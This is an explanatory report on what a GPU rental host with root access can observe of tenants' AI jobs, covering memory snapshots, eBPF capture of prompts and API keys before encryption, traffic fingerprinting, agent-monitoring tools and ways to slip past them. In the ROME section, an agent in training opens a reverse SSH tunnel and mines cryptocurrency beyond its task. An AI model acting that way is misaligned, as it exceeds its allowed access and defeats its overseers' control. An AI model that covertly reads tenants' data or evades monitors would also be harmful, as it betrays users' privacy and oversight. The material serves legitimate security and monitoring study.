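A host operator can learn almost nothing from a manifest that starts plain Ubuntu Linux and then sleeps. But once the tenant logs in and starts work, an operator with root access can read the memory, command line and open files of every program the tenant runs.

A host with root access can look in six places. The table assumes the host reads them from outside the container. A host who opens a shell inside the container is more likely to be noticed, because the shell appears in the tenant's process list.

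| Where root looks | What it takes | Could the tenant notice? | What remains after the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process list | One standard command | No | Only what the host recorded |
| A process's environment variables | Reading one small file | No | Only what the host recorded, plus any saved manifest |
| Files and mounted volumes | Browsing directories | Hardly, though a file's last-read time may change | Everything, until someone deletes it |
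| Logs | Opening a text file | No | Any copies the host made or sent elsewhere |
| Process memory | A snapshot tool and a text search | Perhaps, as a short pause | Only saved snapshots |
| GPU memory | A recent driver, a snapshot tool and some skill in analysis | Probably, as a pause of up to two minutes | Only saved snapshots |

### Processes and their settings

The process list is the quickest place to start. In an example from Kubernetes' *Forensic container analysis* (2023), a container runs a small web program, and the host's ordinary process list shows a shell, a Python script the shell started, and a helper that writes the log. Each has its own line with the full command, and the indentation shows which process started which.

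Command lines can reveal a lot about the AI jobs on a machine. A training command often includes the script's name, the training data folder and settings such as the batch size. A model server's command usually names the model. An agent's process tree tends to change more, since the agent might start a shell that runs git, then a compiler, then a test program within a minute. A programmer working over SSH could produce much the same tree.

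Linux also keeps a file of the environment variables each process started with. If a tenant leaves the manifest blank but logs in and adds an API key to the shell's environment, every program the shell then starts will inherit the key, and it will appear in those programs' files. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)*, the file doesn't show changes a process makes to its variables after starting, and a process can point the file at a different part of its memory. A program that fetches its keys after starting can therefore keep them out of this file, though they will still be in memory.

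### Files, volumes and logs

The container's writable layer contains only what has changed since the container started, so the tenant's own work is easy to find there. In the Kubernetes example, the layer was about 3 kilobytes and held two files, a log and a test file.

Mounted volumes sit outside the writable layer, in other directories on the host's disk or on network storage, and the container's settings list them. AI tenants often keep their largest files there, including training data, model weights and copies of the model saved during training. A folder that gains a new multi-gigabyte weights file every hour is good evidence of training. A single weights file that never changes fits inference better, although it could also be the starting point for a training run that hasn't saved anything yet.

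Logs contain whatever a program prints. A training script typically prints its step number and current error, and a web server prints each request. Logs can also contain secrets by accident. The Kubernetes example was meant to show how to find a secret in memory, so its author sent the program a random key in a web request. The key was part of the request's address, so the program had also recorded it in its log, where anyone reading the log could have found it without searching the memory.

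The serving software determines whether users' prompts reach the disk. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) sent prompts with unique random markers to LM Studio and Ollama, two popular programs for running models locally. By default, LM Studio wrote the prompts to a plain-text log, where they remained days later. Turning off one setting stopped this. The researchers found no prompts in the files Ollama left on disk.

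### What an agent leaves on disk

An agent needs a record of its work to carry on from one step to the next, and much of that record ends up in files. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, the agent that Akash offers as a template. They installed it in a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time, saved a copy of the disk after each, and compared successive copies to see what had changed.

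Nearly all the data was in one hidden folder, .openclaw, in the user's home directory. The session transcripts, the richest source, contain the user's messages, the agent's replies, and each tool call with its exact arguments and result. Some also contain the model's reasoning, but only as much as the model's provider chooses to return. Claude and Gemini return only summaries of the reasoning, but Gruber and Hilgert found those from Gemini 2.5 Flash comprehensive enough to be useful.

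Other files in the folder hold the agent's personality and standing instructions, notes on the user's projects and preferences, scheduled jobs, and keys for the model service and chat accounts. If the user gives instructions through Telegram, the transcript may include their display name, username and account number. A host who had only a wallet address from the marketplace could learn the tenant's name this way.

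When a session is deleted, OpenClaw renames the transcript file and takes the session off its list, but doesn't erase the transcript. It deletes its separate activity logs if they are more than 24 hours old, but only when the logging system starts or its settings change.

Reading the folder takes little skill, because most of the files are in plain text or standard formats, and Gruber and Hilgert published a free tool that extracts and links the contents. Reconstructing why the agent did something is harder, because the traces varied when Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same request under the same conditions. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file of periodic tasks. The configuration files, key stores and folder layout stayed the same each time, so a host could recognise OpenClaw far more reliably than explain a particular action.

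OpenClaw may also be unusually easy to investigate. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier investigation of AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building groups of cooperating agents. That investigation recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls, partly because newer versions of AutoGen had dropped the logging feature.

Several of these traces would be out of place on a machine that only serves a model:

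| Trace | Plain model server | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | In memory, and on disk if logging is on | In memory and usually in saved transcripts |
| Tool definitions | Only inside requests from clients that use tools | In settings, instruction files and requests to the model |
| Memory files | None | Notes on the user, past work and unfinished tasks |
| Child processes | Few, and much the same each time | Shells, browsers, compilers and other programs that vary with the task |
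| Keys for outside services | Perhaps one for downloading weights | Often several, for models, chat, email or code storage |

The first two rows matter when a tenant rents only the model and runs the agent's loop on another machine. The host then cannot access the agent's files and shells, but each request to the model normally includes the agent's instructions, the list of tools it can use and the results of its recent actions. These all pass through the model server's memory.

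### Process memory

Linux lets root read a process's memory as if it were a file. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mem(5)*, access depends on the kind of permission check applied to debuggers, which root on an ordinary host passes. Root still has to know which parts of the memory to copy.

A *snapshot*, or checkpoint, is more convenient. CRIU, an open-source program, copies the state of every process in a container to disk so the container can later resume from that point. Kubernetes has a built-in way to request such a copy, which has been on by default since version 1.30, according to CRIU's website. To use it, the host needs container software that supports the feature and an administrator's certificate for the cluster.

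In the Kubernetes example, the snapshot was 8.6 megabytes and froze the container for about 0.12 seconds. An ordinary text search of the snapshot immediately found the random key. The container kept running and received no sign that anyone had copied it.

Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* warns that a snapshot of a container typically contains all the memory of its processes, including private data and possibly encryption keys. Kubernetes' *KEP-2008*, the design proposal for the feature, describes restoring the copy in an isolated environment and studying it there, so that an attacker who controls the original doesn't find out. Besides searching the snapshot, a host could restore and study an honest tenant's container in the same way, without the tenant finding out.

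Data from earlier requests can remain in memory. In tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, each request left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt in the server's memory after the model had answered. The software copies the text as it unpacks the request and formats it for the model, then releases the memory without wiping it. When 12 users took turns on one server, prompts from 11 of them were still in memory at the end.

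The researchers changed the server to wipe some of these copies. This cut the recoverable text by 69%, but they could still recover prompts from 11 of 12 users, the same number as before. They assumed an attacker running an ordinary program under the user's account, so root on a host machine would have at least as much access. After the server process ended, they found no prompts in the memory areas they examined, but they didn't establish whether the system had overwritten the physical memory.

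A single snapshot shows only one moment, so Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction*, took snapshots every few seconds and compared them, saving only the memory that had changed. In one test, a malicious program ran entirely in memory, stole data from a web server and exited without leaving a file. A chain of 19 snapshots over 43 seconds captured its code, the address it contacted and the data it sent. The snapshots also contained decrypted copies of messages that had crossed the network encrypted.

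Frequent snapshots, however, interrupt the tenant's program and take up storage. Each snapshot froze the web server for about 1.2 seconds. At one snapshot every three seconds, the server would be frozen about two-fifths of the time, which a tenant could easily notice, and the snapshots would fill 18 gigabytes an hour. A much smaller web program froze for about a quarter of a second each time and needed 663 megabytes an hour. In either case, the snapshots could still miss a program that started and finished between them. The saved snapshots outlast the container, so a host could go through them weeks after the lease ended.

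### GPU memory

GPU memory holds the model's weights and the values the model is computing with. It is harder for root to read than ordinary memory because it is on a separate device that the GPU's driver controls.

*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) extends CRIU to save a program's GPU memory as well, without any changes to the tenant's program. On Nvidia GPUs, the driver blocks new work, waits for current operations to finish, and copies the GPU's memory into the host's ordinary memory. CRIU then saves that copy with the rest of the program's state.

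Taking a snapshot of a training run for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion weights, took 77 seconds on an H100 GPU. The job had 54 gigabytes in GPU memory and was frozen for about 50 seconds. On an older A100, the same kind of job was frozen for about two minutes. A tenant watching the training log would see the gap but might mistake it for a slow disk or a network fault. When the paper came out, the method couldn't handle jobs that coordinated GPUs on several machines through Nvidia's communication library.

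A host would seldom need to go to this trouble. The weights are usually on disk too, in files with recognisable names, and the text of prompts is easier to find in ordinary memory. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a model partly on a GPU and partly on the processor. After three requests, all 16 of their markers were still in the host machine's ordinary memory, because the processor prepares the text before the GPU starts work. They tested only one model this way.

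GPU memory can reveal a conversation. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how a program without the host's privileges reconstructed chatbot replies from another program on the same GPU, using data left in a small working area of the GPU. The attack affected only some makers' chips.

### Reading requests before encryption

A host can use *eBPF* to record a container's activity continuously instead of in snapshots. This Linux feature lets root load small programs into the kernel, which runs them whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting, a file opening or a program calling a particular function. Before running an eBPF program, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't damage memory.

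An older method, *ptrace*, lets a monitoring program interrupt another program whenever that program asks the kernel to do something. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) explains that eBPF can slow the watched program much less because it monitors from inside the kernel, which avoids constant switching back and forth.

eBPF can also get around the encryption that protects web traffic. A program that sends a request over HTTPS usually passes the readable text to a library such as OpenSSL, which encrypts it. An eBPF program attached to the library's sending function copies the text just before encryption, and another attached to the receiving function copies the reply just after decryption. The host doesn't need to break the encryption or obtain its key.

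For an API-backed agent, this text normally includes the whole prompt and the model's reply, which contains the next command the agent will run. It also includes the API key, which the agent has to send with each request. Lium recommends fetching the key from an outside store at the last minute, which keeps it out of the manifest, but the key still appears in the request.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring tool built on this idea. The tool records the agent's conversation with its model and, separately, the processes the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. It matches the two records by checking whether a process descends from the agent, whether an action came within about half a second of the model's reply, and whether a filename, address or command in the reply also appears in the action. A second language model then reads the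 combined record and looks for anything suspicious.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much the tool slowed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The slowdown was 3.4% when the agent studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a program, an average of 2.9%. These figures are rough because each task was run only three times with the tool and three times without, and a model's replies vary between runs. A tenant would be unlikely to notice a slowdown that small.

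Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight's detection with three case studies. In the first, hidden instructions in a web page led a programming agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and condensed them to 37, and the second model correctly flagged an attack. In the others, the tool found an agent repeating a failed web search and a team of six agents delaying one another. They report no accuracy rate, and three chosen examples can't show how often the tool would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

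AgentSight cannot link an agent to actions that happen much later. If an agent writes a script and schedules it to run in an hour, the computer's scheduler starts the script, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent, and the half-second window has passed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each exchange with the model an identifying label. The label passes from the agent to any process it starts and any file it writes. If another process later opens that file, it picks up the label.

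In one test of AgentLoupe, an agent scheduled a script that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The tool traced the later connection back to the exchange that produced the script. In another test, one session planted a harmful instruction in a file, and a later session read and followed it. The labels connected the two sessions.

Bao and colleagues used a newer version of Claude Code and measured slowdowns of 4.5% to 8.0% on three similar tasks, averaging five runs of each. They acknowledge that they haven't measured how often the labels spread to unrelated actions or fail to reach related ones. The tool's analysis reported confidence scores of 0.90 and 0.95 in the two cases, but a language model produced those scores, and they are weak evidence of how often the analysis is right.

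### Watching a stranger's agent

Both tools are for people monitoring their own agents. Neither paper describes a host using one on a tenant, and doing so without permission would break TensorDock's rules and presumably Vast.ai's. The same methods would work on a tenant's container, with some complications.

An owner can tell the tool which process is the agent and have it follow that one, but a host would have to find the agent first or watch every process in the container, which would produce a much larger record. AgentLoupe looks for words typical of requests to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which would help the host find the agent. But those words, like an API key in the manifest, could equally come from a chatbot or a translation program.

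The host would also have to attach the eBPF program in the right place. AgentSight's method copies text at the encryption library, which the tenant chose and included in the image. A self-hosted agent may not use such a library at all, because an agent and a model server in the same container can communicate without encryption. AgentSight's method would then collect nothing, but the host could instead attach to the kernel's ordinary functions for sending and receiving data, where the unencrypted text is readable.

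A host would find it harder to judge what the agent did than to record it. In AgentSight's first case study, the second model detected the attack because the agent's actions didn't fit its assigned task. A host could read the assignment in the prompt but wouldn't know what the tenant had agreed with other people. For example, if an agent tests a company's website for security holes, the company might have given permission in an email the host never sees.

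Unlike an owner, a tenant might have a reason to hide from the tool, and could try to do so by using an unusual encryption library or renaming programs. Hiding the prompt completely is much harder, because the agent has to assemble it in memory before sending it.

### Why encrypting the disk doesn't stop root

Encrypting stored data, as Vast.ai advises, protects it only until a job uses it.

Suppose a tenant uploads encrypted medical records to train a model. The training program needs the key, which might come from the manifest, the tenant typing it in, or an outside server. The program decrypts a batch of records and passes them to the GPU. While this happens, both the key and the readable records are in memory, and a snapshot would capture them. If the tenant instead mounts an encrypted folder, programs in the container can use it like a normal folder while it stays open. Root can start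 a program with the same view of the files and read them too.

HTTPS protects the records only on their way to the machine. Akash Network's draft plan for confidential computing describes memory encryption as the way to protect data in use, which encryption in storage and in transit does not cover. According to the draft, this protection is more urgent for Akash than for a large cloud company because tens or even hundreds of independent hosts own Akash's machines.

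Disk encryption can still protect files left behind after a lease, a drive that the host sells or a backup that the job never opens, but only if the host didn't copy the key while the job was running. Storing the key in the manifest is particularly risky, since a host who saved the manifest could decrypt the leftover files at any time.

Keeping data off the host's machine protects it better than encrypting it there. Lium suggests separating the part of a job that holds passwords and keys from the part that needs a GPU. An agent's owner could keep the agent's loop, memory files and keys on their own computer and rent a machine only for the model. The host could still read every prompt sent to the model, but would have no keys to steal unless the agent put one in a prompt.

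### What makes inspection harder

The amount of data is an obstacle for a host with many tenants. A single GPU snapshot can exceed 50 gigabytes, and AgentSight's record of six cooperating agents still had 3,153 events after filtering. A host looking for one API key can search for its typical format. Understanding a week of an agent's work would take far longer, although the host could run a language model on its spare GPUs to read the record.

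Requests and replies may also arrive compressed or in fragments, so AgentLoupe has to reconstruct them before anyone can read them. It captures at most about 128 kilobytes of each piece of encrypted traffic and marks longer pieces as incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw's code changed rapidly during their study, so instructions for reading one version's files may not work for the next.

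*Statically linked* programs contain their own copies of the libraries they use instead of loading shared ones, so a host who attached an eBPF program to the container's shared copy of OpenSSL would get nothing from them. The host would need to find the right function inside each program, which can be difficult if the developer removed the function names. Static linking doesn't hide anything from a memory snapshot, and CRIUgpu also works with statically linked GPU programs.

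Model weights may be the least informative data for their size. *GPUBreach* (2026), a paper on attacks against GPUs, shows that simple statistics on weights copied from GPU memory can identify a model's family. The original Llama 2 and two modified versions, one of them trained for chat, all received a similarity score of 0.99, so the statistics identified them as Llama 2 but couldn't tell them apart. The statistics also couldn't show whether a tenant was using the model to answer customers' questions or to run an agent.

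## What network traffic reveals

Everything a tenant's job sends or receives over the internet passes through the host's equipment. Encryption hides the contents of most of this traffic but not the *metadata*: where each connection goes, when it starts, how long it lasts and how much data it carries. A home router can record much of this metadata, whereas copying requests before a program encrypts them takes root access and some skill.

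### What the host's equipment records

Docker normally gives each container a virtual network card. Data leaves the container in *packets*, small chunks that each carry a destination address, and the host machine's kernel forwards them through the physical card to the router. Standard programs such as tcpdump can record packets on either card. A recording from the virtual card covers one tenant. Traffic from all the machine's tenants normally reaches the router mixed together under the machine's own address.

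Suppose an agent in a container calls Anthropic's API. It first looks up the numerical address of "api.anthropic.com", usually without encryption. It then connects to that address on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The two computers set up encryption in an exchange called the TLS *handshake*, and the agent's first message often includes the server's name in readable form because one address can serve many websites. After the handshake, the host sees only the size, direction and timing of the packets.

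The host learns which service the agent used and roughly how much data it exchanged, but not the prompt or the reply. If the agent opens a web page, the host can learn the site's name but not the specific page or the search terms. The host also sees which addresses connect to the container and the ports they use.

### What hides the destination

Tenants can hide some of this metadata, and some services hide it without the tenant doing anything.

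| What the job uses | What this hides | What the host can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted name lookup | The names the job looks up | The server name in the handshake, and the address |
| Encrypted Client Hello, which encrypts the server name in the handshake | The server name | The address, and the name if the lookup was readable |
| A service on a shared delivery network | Which of the network's customers the job is contacting | The delivery network's address, and any readable names |
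| A relay or aggregator | The model provider behind it | The relay's name and address |
| A VPN | The final destinations | The VPN's address, the total volume and the timing |

Canale and Soulis (2026) ran into most of these obstacles in *Detecting Shadow AI*, where they looked for unapproved agents on companies' Windows computers. Some model providers are still easy to recognise. Anthropic publishes the address ranges it reserves for its API, so a connection to one of them identifies the provider even if the job hides every name.

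Many other services use a *content-delivery network*, a company whose servers pass on traffic for many unrelated websites, so the address alone is weak evidence of which service a tenant contacted. In Canale and Soulis's tests, their detector could identify a provider behind such a network only for the one to five minutes that the provider's name stayed in the computer's temporary list of recent lookups. A host who recorded every lookup as it happened would avoid this limit, unless the tenant encrypted the lookups.

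Aggregators such as OpenRouter resell hundreds of models through a single API. A connection to one suggests that the job uses a language model but doesn't show whose model it is. A private relay can have any name, so a connection to it may not reveal even that a model is in use. Canale and Soulis compiled a list of 184 names and address ranges for AI services, including 25 for aggregators and seven for publicly known relays, but no list can include a relay that a tenant has just set up. However, most agents can switch to a relay through one environment variable, which the host may have in the manifest.

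A VPN combines all the job's traffic into one encrypted connection to the VPN company. This works well against somebody watching the router. It is weaker against root on the host, because if the VPN software runs inside the container, root can watch programs send their traffic to it. Using a VPN is poor evidence of misconduct, since companies routinely use VPNs to reach their internal systems.

### Four jobs and their expected traffic

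The table lists the traffic expected from how each job works. The studies discussed below measured agents and conversations with models, but none recorded a training run or a public inference server on a rented machine.

| Job | Expected traffic | What could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | A large download, then little traffic except large uploads of saved copies of the model (*checkpoints*) | Video processing, backups |
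| Public inference server | A large download, then many small inbound requests, each followed by a stream of small outbound packets | A chat service or a website with live updates |
| API-backed agent | Repeated outbound calls to a model provider, with other connections in between | A customer-service chatbot, a translation program |
| Self-hosted agent | A large download, no calls to a model provider, then outbound visits to varied services | A program that collects web pages, a person browsing remotely |

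Three of the four jobs may begin by downloading model weights, because training often starts from an existing model and the other two need finished weights. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A training run that uploads a checkpoint of that size every hour would be easy to notice. If the run saves its checkpoints only to the host's disk, there could be little network traffic until the tenant collects the result.

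An inference server usually sends its answer piece by piece as the model produces it. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds across ten models answering questions. A server used only by one company's app would show the same timing, but its requests might all come from one address.

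Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, measured the network traffic of three programming agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code) that ran on two rented cloud servers and called models elsewhere through an API. Across 3,114 runs, the average run made about 89 connections and transferred 33 megabytes, far less than a checkpoint. Coding and data-analysis runs averaged about 65 megabytes, and general-knowledge questions about 16.

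Some of an agent's activity never reaches the host's network. When Claude Code searches the web, the model provider's servers run the search, so the host sees only more traffic to the provider. But when Claude Code opens a page, it downloads it directly from the site, so the host sees a DNS lookup and a connection to that site.

A self-hosted agent communicates with its model inside the machine, so that traffic never reaches the physical network card. The best evidence on its outside traffic comes from research agents, which search the web and write a report. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that these agents contacted 70 to 140 domains for each question, which people rarely do in such a short time.

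The sites an agent visits can also reveal the user's question. Jeong and colleagues gave a language model five worked examples and asked it to guess the question from the domains and timings alone. On 20 test questions, another model scored the guesses 0.77 out of 1 for matching the user's purpose and 0.52 for matching the exact subject. When the agent used open models instead of GPT-4, the score for purpose was 0.735. The method still worked with 40% of the visits hidden. The researchers assumed that the user had no VPN, encrypted DNS lookups or Encrypted Client Hello.

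These conditions also favoured the observer because the researchers chose questions that need several sources and told agents to visit at least five pages. They left out some larger models, partly because those often answered from memory instead of searching. A capable self-hosted agent might therefore visit far fewer sites, and one that only edits files in its container might produce almost no traffic.

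### Agents and their twins

The similar-looking jobs in the table are a problem for any detector that relies on behaviour alone. Canale and Soulis call two programs *behavioural twins* if they behave identically but contact different services. For example, an agent might be a script that repeatedly sends requests to a language model and runs the replies as commands. Its twin would be an ordinary automation script with the same processes and the same pattern of connections, but which contacts a software download site. A detector that considers only behaviour must classify both programs the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the ordinary script.

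The researchers tested this on one computer with 12 simulated agents, three other AI programs and nine ordinary workloads, running each five times. Two behavioural rules flagged every twin. One looked for a script that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The researchers' own detector also checked whether the remote service was a known AI service. It flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs, but a single scan had only about a one-in-three chance of catching an agent that connected intermittently.

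This test is too small to give reliable error rates, but the reasoning depends on how closely real programs resemble each other, not on those rates. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a better behavioural detector could use the rhythm of a model's streamed reply, or the delay between the end of a reply and the next command. These clues matter more for a self-hosted agent, because there is no outside model provider to recognise.

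### Identifying agents from encrypted traffic

Several research teams have tried to extract this kind of clue from packet sizes and timing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system designed to tell which agent a person is using. The researchers studied 50 popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users create and share. Some can search the web, run code or make images.

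The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each GPT, had a program enter them in a browser, and kept 7,311 recordings of the encrypted traffic. They divided each recording into 1,800 time slices and counted the packets and bytes sent in each direction per slice. A neural network then learned to identify the GPT from these counts. Making an image, for example, produced some text, a wait and then a large transfer, while a text conversation produced a steadier flow.

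AgentPrint achieved an *F1 score* of 0.866. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system finds most examples of each agent and rarely mislabels others. The score fell to 0.824 when the observer saw only the traffic with ChatGPT and not the browser's connections to other sites. GPTs that mostly produced plain text were harder to tell apart, and the researchers had already removed very short text-only conversations.

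AgentPrint monitored the connection between a user's browser and ChatGPT, while the agents and their tools ran on OpenAI's servers. A GPU host would rarely have that view. The closest case is a tenant who runs an agent service for outside users, since the host would see the traffic from those conversations at the server's end. Even then, AgentPrint would only distinguish among known agents, and would not show whether the service was an agent at all.

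Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify what teams of agents were working on, using only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, without addresses. Teams of two to five agents, all using the same small Llama model, carried out ten kinds of task, including coding, bargaining and analysing contracts. The researchers identified the kind of task with 85.3% balanced accuracy when agents communicated directly with one another and 86.0% when a central planner coordinated them, compared with 10% for guessing. *Balanced accuracy* is the average success rate across the ten kinds, so a common kind can't dominate the result.

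The system reached 66.5% accuracy from a single agent's traffic alone when the agents communicated directly, and 78.0% when they used a planner. But when the researchers trained it on one arrangement and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 52%. A tenant could cause such a drop just by reorganising the agents. The paper also reports its data inconsistently. The abstract gives 2,838 runs and a top accuracy of 90.7%, while the main text gives 3,970 runs and the lower scores above.

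The ANT recordings are closer to what the host of an API-backed agent would see. Li and colleagues used them to test 13 existing traffic-analysis methods, first on separating malicious runs from harmless ones. Every method was right more than 90% of the time, but labelling every run harmless would also score 90.4%, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. One method got exactly that score and caught only three of the 20 malicious runs. Seven of the 13 methods caught fewer than half.

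Four detection methods caught nearly all the attacks on a website but none of the runs where an agent wrote malicious code or tried to break out of a restricted environment. An attack on a website sends unusual traffic to the target, while an agent writing malicious code exchanges text with its model just as it would when writing any other program.

In the second test, the methods sorted runs into five broad types of work, and the best one was right 72.7% of the time. They often confused answering scientific questions with answering general ones, since both involve searching, reading and writing an answer. In the third test, the methods identified what the agent was doing at each step from 47 possible answers, with accuracy ranging from 35.5% to 46.2%. Most of the correct answers were for a few common steps.

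### What the observers knew beforehand

All four traffic studies gave the observer information that a host might not have.

| Study | What the observer already knew | What it had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The user was talking to one GPT at a time, and when the conversation began | Which of 50 GPTs it was |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | The traffic came from a team of agents, and when each run began and ended | Which of ten kinds of task it was |
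| Li and colleagues | The traffic came from one agent, and when each run began and ended | Whether the run was malicious, what type of work it was, and each step |
| Jeong and colleagues | The traffic came from a research agent answering one question | What the question was |

In a *closed* test, every correct answer is on a list the system has already learned. A host's network also carries software updates, file transfers and programs that no researcher included, and one container may run several jobs at once. A system trained only on agents has no category for other traffic, so it would have to label that traffic as an agent's.

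Zhang and colleagues ran a more open test by adding recordings from 166 GPTs outside their list, and the F1 score fell only from 0.866 to 0.848. But the added GPTs were on the same website as the original ones, and the test didn't include a web scraper or a training run.

Accuracy would fall further if the target were rare. In the ANT test, a method called Deep Fingerprinting detected 17 of the 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged two of the 189 harmless ones. If only one job in 1,000 were malicious, the same error rates would produce 85 correct alarms and about 1,060 false ones per 100,000 jobs, so only about one alarm in 13 would be right.

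These tests were harder than a host's task in one respect, because Pouryousef et al. and Li et al. both hid the addresses to make sure that their systems learned from the traffic's shape. A host could look up the address and find that it belongs to Anthropic. For an API-backed agent that makes no effort to hide, this lookup would probably be more useful than any of the classifiers.

Hosts also have a reason to watch for abuse, since complaints about a tenant's traffic are likely to reach them first. The security systems TensorDock lets them use usually check for known bad destinations and suspicious connections, which doesn't require determining whether an agent is responsible.

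### The ROME incident

An ordinary firewall was the first to detect misconduct by ROME, an open-source model for running agents. Its developers, the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describe the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025). They were training the model by *reinforcement learning*, which has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens the behaviour that leads to success. ROME's tasks involved running code and using other tools inside a *sandbox*, an environment meant to limit what the agent could reach.

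Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach resources on the internal network, and some of it resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured limit on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside.

The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The engineers then compared the timestamps of the firewall alerts with their system records and training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The engineers found in the model's logs for those episodes that the agent had started the tool calls that led to the connections.

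In one case, the agent had opened a *reverse SSH tunnel* to an outside address. A firewall typically blocks incoming connections, but in a reverse tunnel the machine inside connects out, and the outside computer can then use that connection to get in. The agent had also diverted some of the GPUs to mining cryptocurrency. The task instructions didn't include either action, and the tasks didn't require them. The developers concluded that the behaviour was a side effect of the training.

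The account comes only from the developers, who give no count of the incidents and reproduce none of the logs, so outsiders can't check how directly the agent's tool calls led to the mining. Even so, it shows that the firewall alone didn't identify the cause. The firewall showed that something on the servers was breaking the rules, but the team needed the agent's logs to trace this to the agent, even though they knew they were training one on those servers.

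A marketplace host who received the same alerts would have less information to interpret them. The same connections could come from a tenant mining deliberately, an intruder who had taken over the container, or an agent acting without instructions. Tenants also use SSH tunnels for legitimate remote access. The job would not fit neatly into any of the four expected patterns, because it combined training with an agent's outbound connections.

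To find the cause, the host would have to match the times of the alerts to records of what the software was doing, as ROME's engineers did. Those records might be in the container, where the host could read them as root, or the tenant might keep them on another machine. Under TensorDock's agreement, the host would also need the company's written consent before looking.

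## What GPU and power readings reveal about training and inference

A host can learn something about a job from the GPU's power draw, temperature and memory use, without opening the tenant's files or recording traffic. The GPU measures these continually, and the host can read the figures at any time. They contain no prompts, weights or training data.

Most research on these readings comes from AI governance. Some proposed rules would restrict very large training runs, or require developers to report them, while leaving inference alone. Enforcing such a rule requires knowing which GPUs are being used for training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that cloud companies act as "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers". That would work only if the companies could classify their tenants' jobs as training or inference.

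The broadest test of whether GPU and power readings can reveal training is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* by Rahman and Tajdari (2026). The paper mentions a US order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A single H100 doing 400 trillion operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach that threshold. Such thresholds therefore concern large data centres and not somebody renting out a gaming card at home, though the home host can take the same readings.

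### What NVML reports

The readings come through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), the built-in interface for monitoring and managing NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* lists utilisation, memory, temperature, power, clock speeds and running processes among the data a program can query. According to the guide, NVML also underlies nvidia-smi, the usual command-line tool for checking a GPU. NVIDIA's manual for that tool describes an option that repeats the readings every five seconds, or at an interval the user chooses, until stopped, so a single command could log a tenant's whole rental.

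Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine GPU metrics once a second. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides them, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the job.

| Reading | What it measures | What it can show about an AI job |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of the time in which the GPU was running anything | Pauses between steps or requests |
| Memory utilisation | Share of the time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory | Whether the job leans heavily on memory |
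| Memory used | Gigabytes that programs have reserved | Rough size of the job, and when it stops growing |
| Power draw | Watts | How hard the GPU is working |
| Temperature | Degrees Celsius | A slow, smoothed version of the power draw |
| Processor clock | Speed of the GPU's computing units | Whether the GPU has sped up or slowed down for the job |
| Memory clock | Speed of the GPU's memory | Whether the GPU is active or resting |
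| Data sent from the GPU (PCIe) | Traffic to the rest of the machine | Results or saved weights leaving |
| Data received by the GPU (PCIe) | Traffic from the rest of the machine | Weights or training data arriving |

GPU utilisation is easy to misread. A light job that never pauses can show 100%, because the figure measures how much of the time the GPU is busy, regardless of how much of the chip is in use.

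The readings are also coarse. Each utilisation figure covers between a sixth of a second and a full second, depending on the GPU, according to the Chromium browser project's copy of NVIDIA's programming file for NVML. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes NVML's power figure as a one-second average, too slow to pick out short bursts of text generation or the gaps between them. The study instead used NVML's running total of energy used. A host that takes one reading a second can't properly follow any cycle shorter than about two seconds.

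On Vast.ai, only one tenant has each GPU at a time, so the readings describe one tenant's work, though they may combine several of that tenant's programs.

### Forward pass, backward pass and update

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides each training step into three phases. The *forward pass* runs the model on a batch of examples, the *backward pass* traces the error back through the layers to each weight, and the *optimizer update* adjusts the weights. Inference has only the forward pass.

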